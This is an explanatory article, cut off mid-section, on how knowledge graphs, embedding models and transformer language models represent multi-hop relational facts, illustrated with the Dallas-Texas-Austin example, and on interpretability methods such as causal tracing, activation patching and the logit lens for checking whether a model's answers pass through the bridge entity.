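# How neural models represent multi-hop relational facts, and how their inferences can be checked

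## What is a multi-hop fact, and what does checking one involve?

A multi-hop fact links two things through at least one other thing. Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin, so Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. That last statement comes from joining two simpler facts at Texas, so it is true even if no one has written it down. Databases make such joins by following links. Language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, often give the answers that a correct join would give. But a right answer doesn't show that the model made the join, and checking that is much harder than checking the answer.

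### Entities, relations and triples

An entity is a thing that facts are about, such as a person, a city or a number. A relation is a type of link between two entities, such as "is the capital of". One fact, written as first entity, relation, second entity, is a triple. The Dallas example needs two of them:

- (Dallas, is in the state, Texas)
- (Texas, has the capital, Austin)

A collection of triples forms a knowledge graph, a network with entities as its nodes and relations as labelled arrows between them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, bases its format for exchanging facts on this structure. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines a graph as a set of triples. Because each triple links only two entities, a graph can represent a relation among three or more only indirectly. A graph is also a snapshot with no built-in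 way to represent time, so recording who was mayor of Dallas in 1963 requires additional structure.

Different entities can also share a name, as do Dallas in Texas and the village of Dallas in Moray, Scotland. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) explains that a graph with a fixed schema removes this ambiguity by giving each entity a unique identifier. A language model receives only the string "Dallas" and has to work out from context which place is meant.

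### Chaining relations

If a relation gives exactly one result for each entity, it behaves like a function. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write a fact as r(e) = e′ and a chain of two facts as one function applied to the output of another. For Dallas:

state(Dallas) = Texas
capital(Texas) = Austin
capital(state(Dallas)) = Austin

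In general, a two-hop fact has the form r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃. Each application of a relation is a hop, and the intermediate entity, e₂ = r₁(e₁), is the bridge entity. The question "what is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" describes the bridge entity as "the state containing Dallas" without naming it, so the reader has to work out which state that is.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) defines a k-hop fact as one reached by applying k relations in turn, each to the result of the one before, with k − 1 bridge entities between the start and the answer. "The river that runs through the capital of the state containing Dallas" takes three hops and has two bridge entities, Texas and Austin. A Datalog rule, an if-then rule over relations, can state a chain for all entities at once. For example, if x is in state y, and y has capital z, then z is the capital of the state containing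 x.

Many relations are not functions, though. *Multiple values*, a page in a tutorial on querying the public knowledge graph Wikidata, gives a person's children and a country's official languages as relations that can properly have several values. Dallas lies in one state but in five counties (Dallas, Collin, Denton, Kaufman and Rockwall), so "the seat of the county containing Dallas" has five correct answers: Dallas, McKinney, Denton, Kaufman and Rockwall. In such cases r(e) is a set, and the next hop has to start from each of its members.

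A later hop can also narrow a set of entities back down. Dallas lies in five counties, all in Texas, so "the state containing the county containing Dallas" has one answer but five chains leading to it, and no single county is the correct bridge entity. Researchers mostly avoid this problem. Yang and colleagues use only facts whose second entity is the only one or the best-known one. This keeps the experiments clean, but the results may not carry over to relations like "has child".

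A graph may also have no value for a relation, either because none exists, as with the capital of Dallas, or because the graph is missing it. Nickel and colleagues describe two ways to read a missing triple. The closed-world assumption treats the fact as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. They favour the more cautious open-world assumption, with good reason, since Freebase, a large early knowledge graph, had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it. A single missing triple blocks every chain that runs through it.

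### How a transformer processes the question

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the description that most later work on the insides of these models relies on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back:

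x ← x + attention(x)
x ← x + MLP(x)

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. It carries results from early layers to later ones but does no processing of its own.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At position i, a head computes a weight A(i, j) for each position j up to and including i, and these weights add up to 1. It takes a vector v(j) from each of those positions, forms the weighted sum Σ A(i, j)·v(j), and writes a transformed version of that sum into the residual stream at i. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It passes the vector there through a large bank of artificial neurons and adds the output back at the same position.

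After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continues with "Austin". If it makes both hops, a representation of Texas has to enter the residual stream at "Dallas" or a later token, since earlier tokens cannot access information from later ones. A later layer then has to combine this representation with the request for a capital and raise the score of "Austin". Both steps have to happen in a single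 forward pass, before the model produces any output. Any representation of Texas, the bridge entity, would be an unlabelled pattern in a vector of perhaps thousands of numbers, so finding it takes special tools.

The same architecture can also reach "Austin" in fewer steps, without using Texas. Attention heads bring "Dallas" and "capital" together at the last position, and an MLP block then produces "Austin" because it learned to associate the answer with those two words during training. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer that skips the intended chain.

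### Where the facts are and where the reasoning happens

A model can use facts stored in its weights, which are numbers set by training that stay the same from one prompt to the next, or facts given in the prompt. If a prompt begins "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin.", anyone can read the premises and work out what follows from them. If the prompt contains only the question, the premises are somewhere in billions of weights, and people usually test whether the model has them by asking about each hop separately. A model that answers both of these questions correctly may still get the combined question wrong. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that models failed to combine facts even with 97% accuracy on single facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that a model may retrieve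 the bridge entity but not use it.

The other distinction is between latent reasoning, which happens inside the network and leaves no text, and chain of thought, which the model writes out before its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on both, calls them implicit and explicit reasoning. Writing out the reasoning also changes the computation. A model that has to answer immediately has no written intermediate step to use, but once a model has written "Dallas is in Texas", every later forward pass can attend to the token "Texas", and only a one-hop question remains.

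Latent reasoning also matters for safety. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, point out that it is less visible than written reasoning and hard to monitor. Written reasoning can be read, but Pan and colleagues note that whether it reflects how the model reached its answer is a separate question.

### Truth, validity and the route to the answer

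"Is the model right about Dallas?" can mean three things.

It can mean: is the answer true? Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and an atlas will confirm it.

Checking a multi-hop fact can mean asking whether the answer follows from the given facts, a relation logicians call entailment. Under the W3C definition, one graph entails another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is true. A reasoning step is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, even if the premises are false. For example, if a prompt states that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Houston, the answer that follows for the capital of the state containing Dallas is Houston, not Austin.

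Checking can also mean asking whether the model reached its answer through Texas. This question is about one particular computation, so looking up the facts or checking the logic can't answer it. An explanation of a model's answer is faithful when it reflects how the model reached that answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. For example, the explanation "It worked out the state, then looked up the capital" may be false even if the model answers perfectly.

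The three come apart in practice. In the table, every prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

| What happens | Facts to check against | Answer | True? | Follows from the facts? | Through Texas? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model retrieves Texas, then its capital | The real ones | Austin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model has memorised a link from Dallas to Austin | The real ones | Austin | Yes | Yes | No |
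| The model retrieves Texas but has the wrong capital in its weights | The real ones | Houston | No | No | Yes |
| The prompt says Houston is the capital of Texas, and the model uses this | The prompt's | Houston | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same prompt, but the model falls back on its memorised link | The prompt's | Austin | Yes | No | No |

The second row causes most of the difficulty in checking. Text about Texas often mentions Dallas and Austin together, frequently with the word "capital" nearby, so a model can learn the link directly. Its answer is true and follows from the two triples, because entailment depends on the facts and the conclusion, not on how the model reached that conclusion. A checker who looks only at the output therefore cannot tell this model from the one in the first row.

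If Texas moved its capital to Waco and someone updated that one fact in both models' weights, the model that goes through Texas would answer "Waco" for Dallas. The model that memorised the link from Dallas to Austin would still answer "Austin", and would need a separate correction for every Texan city it had memorised this way.

One way to look for shortcuts is to remove part of the query. In their paper on shortcuts, Yang and colleagues say a model could exploit one if it can answer correctly after seeing only part of the query. They describe two types. In a subject-object shortcut, the model links the first entity directly to the answer because the two often occur together in its training text. In a relation-object shortcut, the model gives an answer that often goes with the wording of the relation, such as "United States" after "the country of", without using the first entity. By their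 count, 85% of the test queries in one earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) turns this idea into a routine test. For each two-hop fact, its dataset has the full question, the two single-hop questions, and two versions of the full question with a part removed. For "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?", one version omits the person ("What is the capital of the country of citizenship of?") and the other omits the first relation ("What is the capital of Stephen Harper?"). A model that answers "Ottawa" to either version did not need the whole chain. For Dallas, the equivalent of the second version would be "What is the capital of Dallas?"

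This kind of test can suggest that a model is using a shortcut, but it can't prove it. A model might treat "the capital of Dallas" as a clumsy way of asking about the state, and still go through Texas to reach "Austin". Failing on the damaged question doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the shortcut might need the full wording.

A stricter approach is to discard suspicious facts before testing. Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents, as a stand-in for training data they could not see, and kept only facts whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same document. This filter would exclude Dallas and Austin, researchers' favourite example of two-hop reasoning, for which a shortcut is unusually likely.

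There is also direct evidence about the route the model takes in this example. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the internal activity they had identified with Texas and switched on activity identified with California, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered "Sacramento", which a direct link from Dallas to Austin could not produce. But they also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route on the same prompt. They present the case as an existence proof, and say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

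So there is often no plain yes or no answer to whether a model passes through Texas. In the earlier of the two 2024 papers, Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may add together several pathways, from shallow word association to real multi-hop reasoning, and that the multi-hop pathway can exist without determining the output. Liu and colleagues raise another possibility, that a model encodes "capital of the state containing" as a single relation. Such a model would never pass through Texas, even though it had not memorised any particular pair of cities.

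## How do logic and vector embeddings represent a chain of relations?

A logic program joins two facts by matching the name they share, and it can show why each of its conclusions follows. A vector embedding represents each entity as a list of learned numbers and joins facts by doing arithmetic on those numbers. It can be used to guess facts that nobody recorded, but it doesn't show the reasons for those guesses.

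### A rule and its derivation tree

Take a family of four. Ann is the parent of Ben, and Ben is the parent of Cara and Dan. In Datalog, where ":-" means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and", the facts and the grandparent rule look like this:

```
parent(ann, ben).
parent(ben, cara).
parent(ben, dan).

grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The capital letters are variables. To apply the rule, the program looks for two parent facts where the second person in one is the first person in the other. Two pairs match: Ann–Ben with Ben–Cara, and Ann–Ben with Ben–Dan. The program adds grandparent(ann, cara) and grandparent(ann, dan), then runs the rule again on the larger set of facts, finds nothing new and stops. The repetition matters for rules that refer to themselves, such as "a parent of an ancestor is an ancestor", which can follow a chain of any length. The process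 always ends because Datalog rules can't create new entities, so they can derive only a finite number of facts.

A derivation tree records why a conclusion holds:

```
grandparent(ann, cara)      rule, with X = ann, Y = ben, Z = cara
├── parent(ann, ben)        given
└── parent(ben, cara)       given
```

Anyone can check this tree without trusting the program that produced it, by confirming that the two leaves are in the data and that the step above them matches the rule. The tree also shows the bridge entity, Ben. Deleting parent(ben, cara) breaks this tree, and the conclusion then no longer follows unless another tree supports it. The conclusion that Dallas is in Texas has five trees, one through each of five counties, so it would still follow if any one of them failed.

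### The same chain as matrix multiplication

Logicians treat a relation as a set of pairs, and composing two relations gives a third. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026), a paper on language models, uses this algebra. A relation can also be written as a table of 0s and 1s. In the table P below, a 1 means that the person on the left is a parent of the person at the top. Multiplying P by itself gives the grandparent relation.

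```
P       Ann  Ben  Cara  Dan       P×P     Ann  Ben  Cara  Dan
Ann      0    1    0     0        Ann      0    0    1     1
Ben      0    0    1     1        Ben      0    0    0     0
Cara     0    0    0     0        Cara     0    0    0     0
Dan      0    0    0     0        Dan      0    0    0     0
```

The entry for x and z in the product is the sum, over every person y, of P(x, y) × P(y, z). Each term is 1 if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, and 0 otherwise, so the entry counts the bridge entities. Ann and Cara have one bridge entity. With counties as the bridge entities, the entry for Dallas and Texas would be 5. The count shows that a chain exists, but not which entities it ran through.

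In *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, Guu, Miller and Liang (2015) start from this exact version and then loosen it. Suppose the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) represents Ann. Multiplying it by P gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which represents Ben. Multiplying by P again gives (0, 0, 1, 1), which represents the set containing Cara and Dan, so one vector can represent several answers.

Exact tables get large, though. The part of Freebase that Guu and colleagues used has 75,043 entities, so one relation would need over 5.6 billion cells, nearly all of them 0. The tables also have the same gaps as the graph. In May 2015 Freebase had an entry for Tad Lincoln, Abraham Lincoln's son, but not his ethnicity, and multiplying the tables can't supply it. Guu and colleagues keep the multiplication but use much shorter vectors and learn the numbers from the data. Short vectors can't store every fact separately,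 so the model has to learn regularities, such as that children tend to share their parents' ethnicity.

### Learning the vectors

Learning such regularities is a much older idea. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small neural network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 12 relations such as father, wife and aunt. Each person and each relation had its own input unit, so the input for "Colin" contained no information about Colin's age or nationality. The person units fed one group of six units, and the relation units fed another. Two more layers combined the results and passed them to 24 output units, one for each possible answer.

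Hinton trained the network twice, from different random starting weights, on 100 of the 104 cases and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Four test cases is very few, and the features the network learned without being given them are more interesting than its score. One unit mostly separated English people from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

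Some of the 12 relations could be expressed as chains of others. Colin's aunts are Jennifer, his father's sister, and Margaret, the wife of his mother's brother. But "aunt" had its own input unit, so the network could go from Colin to his aunts without representing either of his parents on the way.

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, turned each relation into an operation that can be repeated. An entity is a vector a, a relation is a matrix R, and the product R·a should land near the vector of the right answer. In their example, the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and the relation "+3" is a turn of 108 degrees. The digit 4 is at 144 degrees, so adding 3 leads to 252 degrees, where 7 is. Relations can also be chained, so "+3" followed by "+1" is a turn of 144 degrees, the same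 as "+4". After training on 70 of the 90 facts, their system had found an equivalent arrangement and got all 90 right.

Training can't simply pull R·a towards the right answer b, because the distance is smallest when every vector and matrix is zero. Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximise the logarithm of this fraction, in which v runs over all the entities:

exp(−‖R·a − b‖²) / Σ exp(−‖R·a − v‖²)

The fraction is large only if R·a is closer to b than to anything else. Most later embedding methods also contrast right answers with wrong ones, usually made by replacing one entity in a true triple with a random one.

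On the family trees, the system correctly completed all 12 facts that Paccanaro and Hinton had held out. It could even name Colin's aunts when both facts about them were missing from training. In a follow-up, *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, they left out 28 of 112 facts, and the system could generally still complete all of them. (Their total is 112 and Hinton's is 104 because Hinton counted a question with two right answers as one case.)

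### Adding, rotating and multiplying

Later models differ mainly in the operation they use to represent a relation. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced TransE, which represents a relation as a vector added to an entity's vector. Hierarchies motivated this design. In a family tree drawn on paper, for example, going from parent to child can be the same downward step everywhere.

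*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses complex numbers, which are points in a plane, as coordinates, and a relation rotates each coordinate by some angle. *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) presents DistMult, in which a relation multiplies each coordinate by a number. This is equivalent to using a matrix with zeros off its diagonal. Full-matrix models, of which RESCAL is the best known, allow any matrix.

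In the table, h and t are the vectors of the first and second entity, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

| Model | Relation r | Score of the triple (h, r, t) | Relation r, then relation s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransE | A vector to add | −‖h + r − t‖ | r + s |
| RotatE | An angle for each coordinate | −‖h ∘ r − t‖ | Add the angles |
| DistMult | A multiplier for each coordinate | Sum of hᵢ × rᵢ × tᵢ | r ∘ s |
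| Full matrix | A matrix W | hᵀ W t | W for r times W for s |

The Dallas example works as follows, with made-up numbers.

- **TransE:** Dallas is (1, 0), "is in the state" is (2, 1) and "has the capital" is (0, 3). The first hop leads to Texas at (3, 1) and the second to Austin at (3, 4). The combined relation is (2, 4), which goes from Dallas to Austin in one step.
- **RotatE:** With a single coordinate, Dallas is at 20 degrees and the relations are turns of 50 and 100 degrees. Texas is then at 70 degrees and Austin at 170. The combined relation is a turn of 150 degrees.
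- **DistMult:** Dallas is (1, 2) and the relations are (3, 0.5) and (2, 4). The hops give (3, 1) and then (6, 4), and the combined relation is (6, 2). A candidate answer at (0.8, 0.6) scores 6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 7.2, while one at (0, 1) scores only 4.

DistMult has the obvious flaw that swapping h and t leaves the score unchanged, so (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama) always score the same. Sun and colleagues explain that this does little harm on Freebase data because a country can't have a nationality, which makes the second triple easy to rule out.

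They also list DistMult among the models that cannot infer composition, even though Yang, Yih and colleagues composed its relations with some success. The two claims probably don't conflict, because composition can work in practice without the model guaranteeing it. In TransE, if both hops fit exactly, so that h + r = m and m + s = t, then h + r + s = t. DistMult's score is not a distance, and high scores on two hops don't guarantee a high score on the chain. Yang, Yih and colleagues say in a footnote that the assumptions behind their composition method may not hold in their own implementation.

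The method still found useful rules. For each relation, it searched for sequences of other relations whose matrices, when multiplied, came close to that relation's matrix. For example, "born in location" followed by "location in country" came close to "nationality". The search for two-hop rules took two minutes, compared with nine for AMIE, a conventional rule-mining program, and the rules from DistMult and full-matrix embeddings made more accurate predictions than AMIE's. But closeness between matrices shows only that a rule tends to hold in the data. A Datalog program with the nationality rule would give the wrong nationality to the many people who are not citizens of the country they were born in, and its derivation tree would still be valid.

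### When the order of relations matters

The mother of a person's spouse is their mother-in-law, while the spouse of a person's mother is usually their father. TransE represents both chains by the same point, because x + spouse + mother equals x + mother + spouse. RotatE adds the same two angles in either order, and DistMult multiplies the same numbers. All three models therefore produce the same ranked list of answers for both chains, whatever values result from training.

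TransE also has a problem with "spouse". Adding the "spouse" vector twice has to lead back to the same person, so the vector has to be zero, which puts both members of a couple at the same point. RotatE avoids this by using half turns, which return to the start when applied twice.

Multiplying full matrices can give different results in different orders. Suppose each person is a pair of numbers, the "spouse" matrix swaps the two numbers, and the "mother" matrix doubles the first one:

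```
spouse = [0 1]      mother = [2 0]
         [1 0]               [0 1]

(1, 3) × spouse = (3, 1)      (3, 1) × mother = (6, 1)   mother of the spouse
(1, 3) × mother = (2, 3)      (2, 3) × spouse = (3, 2)   spouse of the mother
```

This freedom requires many more learned numbers. On FB15k, a Freebase dataset with 14,951 entities, Bordes and colleagues put TransE at 0.81 million and RESCAL at 87.8 million. More freedom also doesn't always improve predictions. When Yang, Yih and colleagues tested single missing facts on the same dataset, DistMult ranked the right entity in its top ten 57.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the full-matrix model. The full matrices did better among the top 1,000 predictions from three-hop rules, where there is more for them to represent.

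Often the order of the relations doesn't matter in practice, because only one order makes sense. Dallas has a state but no capital, so nobody asks for the state of the capital of Dallas. Kinship is harder because both orders usually lead to a real person.

Several recent models use operations that depend on order but need fewer numbers than a full matrix. *RelBall* (2026) uses "wife's father" and "father's wife" to show that order matters, and combines scaling with quaternion rotations. A quaternion is a four-part number that can describe a rotation in three dimensions, where the order of rotations matters. For the basic quaternions i and j, i × j = k but j × i = −k. *QuatE-D* (2025) also composes relations by multiplying quaternions. It gives the example of a department head who oversees a professor who advises a student, and infers that the head indirectly advises the student. The arithmetic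 can represent that conclusion, but whether it is true depends on what "advises" means.

Another problem is that a model may be unable to represent a chain of two relations as a single relation. *SMART* (2025) uses simple geometric operations such as shifts, rotations, reflections and scalings, and notes that combining two of them doesn't always give another. For instance, a scaling followed by a rotation is neither. *Relations Are Channels* (2026) proves that its model doesn't have this problem. It represents a relation as a set of matrices used together, and forms a chain by multiplying every matrix in the first set by every matrix in the second. A relation with three matrices followed by one with two gives a relation with six, which is larger but still allowed.

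The same paper proves a limit on models that use a single operator for each relation. Such a model can't exactly reproduce a relation's 0/1 table if the table's rank (roughly, the number of independent rows) is greater than the length of the vectors. For example, the table linking the 50 US states to their capitals has rank 50, so vectors of length 20 are too short. But most uses need only a correct ranking, which can require far fewer dimensions. If the 50 states are spaced evenly around a circle, with each capital at the same point as its state, a score that measures closeness will rank every right answer first in only two dimensions.

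*Is Architectural Complexity Overrated?* (2025) argues that a simple model, which splits each vector into a phase and a size, can handle inverse relations and composition without quaternions. Standard benchmarks are a poor test of this claim. Sun and colleagues cite a finding that almost 81% of the test facts in FB15k follow from another direct link between the same two entities, so a model can do well on those facts without chaining relations.

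### How errors build up along a path

In the examples above, every hop lands exactly on an entity. With learned vectors, hops rarely do, and some of the error is unavoidable. If TransE fitted every fact perfectly, Dallas, Houston and every other city in Texas would have to be at the same point, "Texas minus the vector for 'is in the state'". Keeping the cities distinct therefore means accepting some error. Relations with several right answers are especially hard for TransE. In Yang, Yih and colleagues' tests, it put the right second entity in its top ten for only 17.4% of facts with one-to-many relations, compared with 83.2% for many-to-one relations.

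Small errors add up over a chain. If each hop in TransE misses by 0.2 in the same direction, five hops miss by 1.0. With matrices, later hops also transform the earlier errors, so a matrix that doubles a coordinate doubles any error in it. A database doesn't have this problem, since each hop starts from an exact entity.

To measure the damage, Guu and colleagues turned random walks through Freebase and WordNet, a database of links between words, into path queries of up to five hops, such as "Tad Lincoln / parents / location". Their main measure is the mean quantile, the average share of wrong answers that a model ranks below the right one. Random guessing gives about 50%.

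A full-matrix model trained only on single facts scored 49.3%, no better than chance, on Freebase chains whose every link it had seen in training. It had learned the links to some extent, since it scored 85.3% on single missing facts. Guu and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate along the chain. Standard training stops adjusting the model for a fact once the right answer outscores the wrong ones by a fixed margin, and any remaining error carries over into the next hop.

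Their remedy was to train on whole paths as well as single facts, so that the vector after each hop has to be good enough to start the next one. These are the mean quantiles on chains that exact traversal of the training graph could answer, and on chains with at least one link missing:

| Model, on Freebase | All links seen: single facts → paths | Link missing: single facts → paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
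| Full matrix | 49.3% → 82.1% | 49.4% → 70.6% |
| Diagonal matrix (DistMult) | 49.3% → 84.5% | 50.2% → 72.8% |
| TransE | 85.3% → 87.5% | 72.4% → 76.3% |

The two matrix models gained most from path training, while TransE was already fairly good. A more obvious fix, adding a penalty for the distance between each hop's result and the right entity, didn't help at any strength tested. Path training also improved most results on single facts, cutting TransE's error on WordNet by 43%. This is probably because it makes chains more consistent with single relations. If "parents" followed by "location" usually leads to a person's place of birth, the product of the matrices for "parents" and "location" should resemble the matrix for "place of birth", and path training did bring such matrices closer together.

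Even so, none of the three gets above 88% on Freebase chains whose links are all in the training data, while multiplying the 0/1 tables would get every one right. Embeddings are useful for the chains with missing links, where exact traversal finds nothing.

### What a high score justifies

A high score means the candidate fits the path's endpoint better than most other candidates do. If the model has done well on similar held-out questions, that is a reason to take the answer seriously. But the score doesn't show that any chain of recorded facts leads to the answer, or that the pattern behind it is a valid rule.

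Sun and colleagues used the Countries benchmark to test composition. One of its tasks is to place a country in a region using the rule that if a country's neighbour is in a region, the country is too. RotatE scored a perfect 1.00 on this task. On a harder version with an extra hop, it scored 0.95, against 0.52 for DistMult. But the rule doesn't always hold. Israel, for example, is in Asia but borders Egypt, which is mostly in Africa. A model that does well on this benchmark has learned to make a reliable guess from neighbours, but its score for a given country doesn't show whether that country is an exception.

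Embeddings also tend to return answers to questions that have none in the data. Guu and colleagues give the example of asking for the ethnicity of Abraham Lincoln's daughter, who did not exist. Datalog would return nothing, but a vector model applies "daughter" and then "ethnicity" to Lincoln's vector and ranks the results, even though the intermediate vector corresponds to nobody. The resulting ethnicity may well be what a daughter's would have been, which is useful if the person asking knows that she is hypothetical.

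Paccanaro and Hinton added a "don't know" answer for questions that the data doesn't answer. After training the vectors, they fitted a cut-off for each relation, using some questions with answers and some without. They tested all 288 combinations of person and relation in the family trees. When the data had no answer, such as for who Christopher's father is, the system almost always gave "don't know" a probability of 1. That is the right response under the open-world assumption, since Christopher did have a father. But the cut-off is learned from examples, so it can fail on a relation or entity unlike those it was fitted on.

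A reader can inspect the intermediate steps in a chain of vectors. The formula gives the vector for the first hop, so the reader can check which entities are nearest to it. If Texas is nearest after the first hop from Dallas, the model has passed through a vector close to the one for Texas. Guu and colleagues did this check for a query that started from Tad Lincoln, and the model trained on paths kept the right entities near the top further along the chain. The check works only when the model applies the relations one at a time, not when it has a single learned relation for the whole chain.

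One practical way to combine the two is to use an embedding to predict missing triples and a Datalog program to chain them. The derivation tree then shows which leaves came from the data and which are predictions, so a person can check the predictions before relying on the conclusion. Proving that a network itself follows a set of rules is harder, and researchers have made the most progress with certain graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph.

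## How does a language model represent a single relation?

TransE was designed to represent a relation as a vector to add, but a language model learns its own representation, so researchers have to find out after training how it represents a relation like "is in the city of". They now have a fairly good account of how a model recalls one stored fact, although the first version was too simple. Papers on recall call the first entity of a triple the subject and the second the object or attribute.

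### Tracing one fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the hidden state (the residual stream vector) at every token and layer.
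2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses track of the subject.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden state with its saved clean version.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored state carries information the answer depends on. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise cuts that probability from 92.3% to 0.1%.

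Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the top layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there.

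The effect in the middle layers came mostly from the MLP blocks. Restoring their output at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues also restored individual states while keeping the later MLP blocks at that token corrupted. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that a clean "Space Needle" is useful only after the MLP blocks have processed it. They proposed that the middle MLP blocks store facts about a subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of those blocks could store any given fact.

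### What activation patching can show

Causal tracing is one form of activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the general technique as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Instead of a noisy input, the other input can be the same sentence with the Eiffel Tower as its subject, and a successful patch then changes "Seattle" to "Paris".

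A positive result is causal evidence that the patched state carries information that affects the answer. It doesn't show that the model stores the fact at that layer, because the state at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers have added.

The result also depends on the comparison prompt. If that prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, patching tests only what differs between the Eiffel Tower and the Space Needle, and anything they share will seem not to matter. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists the choice of corrupted prompt among the method's pitfalls and recommends using several. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the corruption method or the measure of success can change the conclusion. It recommends swapping in another subject rather than adding noise, because noise may push the model into states that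 never occur in normal use. Researchers also often restore a block of neighbouring layers together, ten in the Space Needle example, because one layer's MLP output has little effect alone, so a peak at "layer 15" may reflect the combined effect of the layers around it.

### How the relation and the subject meet

Causal tracing finds where important information is, but not how it reaches the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies this by blocking attention, the only route between tokens. If the model becomes less likely to give the correct answer when the last token can't attend to the subject in a few layers, important information was moving from the subject to the last token in those layers.

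They tried this on about 1,200 facts each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and the critical layers for this were earlier. For "Beats Music is owned by", this gives three steps:

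1. Early MLP blocks add many facts about Beats Music to the vector at "Music", before the model has read which fact the prompt asks for.
2. Attention brings information about "is owned by" to the last token.
3. Attention heads in higher layers use it to extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music".

Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions, so the account doesn't explain the rest. They also found that the attention heads that do the extracting often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, which fits poorly with the idea that MLP blocks store the facts and attention only copies them.

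### Reading a hidden state with the logit lens

Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the early layers had added. This method applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into token scores, to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For the last token of "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

They then checked the top 50 tokens for each subject against words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. In the higher layers, close to half of the tokens matched. Even the best of the vectors that the subject's tokens start with averaged only 19% in GPT-2 XL and 29% in GPT-J, so most of the matching words come from processing inside the network.

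*PatchLens* (2026) explains that the logit lens shows what information is present in a state, not what the model will output or what information it uses. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and they may use information that never ranks near the top.

The logit lens can also give misleading results. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. The tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction for each layer, is meant to fix this. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also finds the logit lens's top tokens hard to trust in early layers.

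Another problem with the Dallas example is that the lens could show "Texas" at the token "Dallas" for two reasons. The model may have retrieved the state to find its capital, or it may only be predicting the next word, since "Texas" often follows "Dallas" in ordinary text.

### Training a probe

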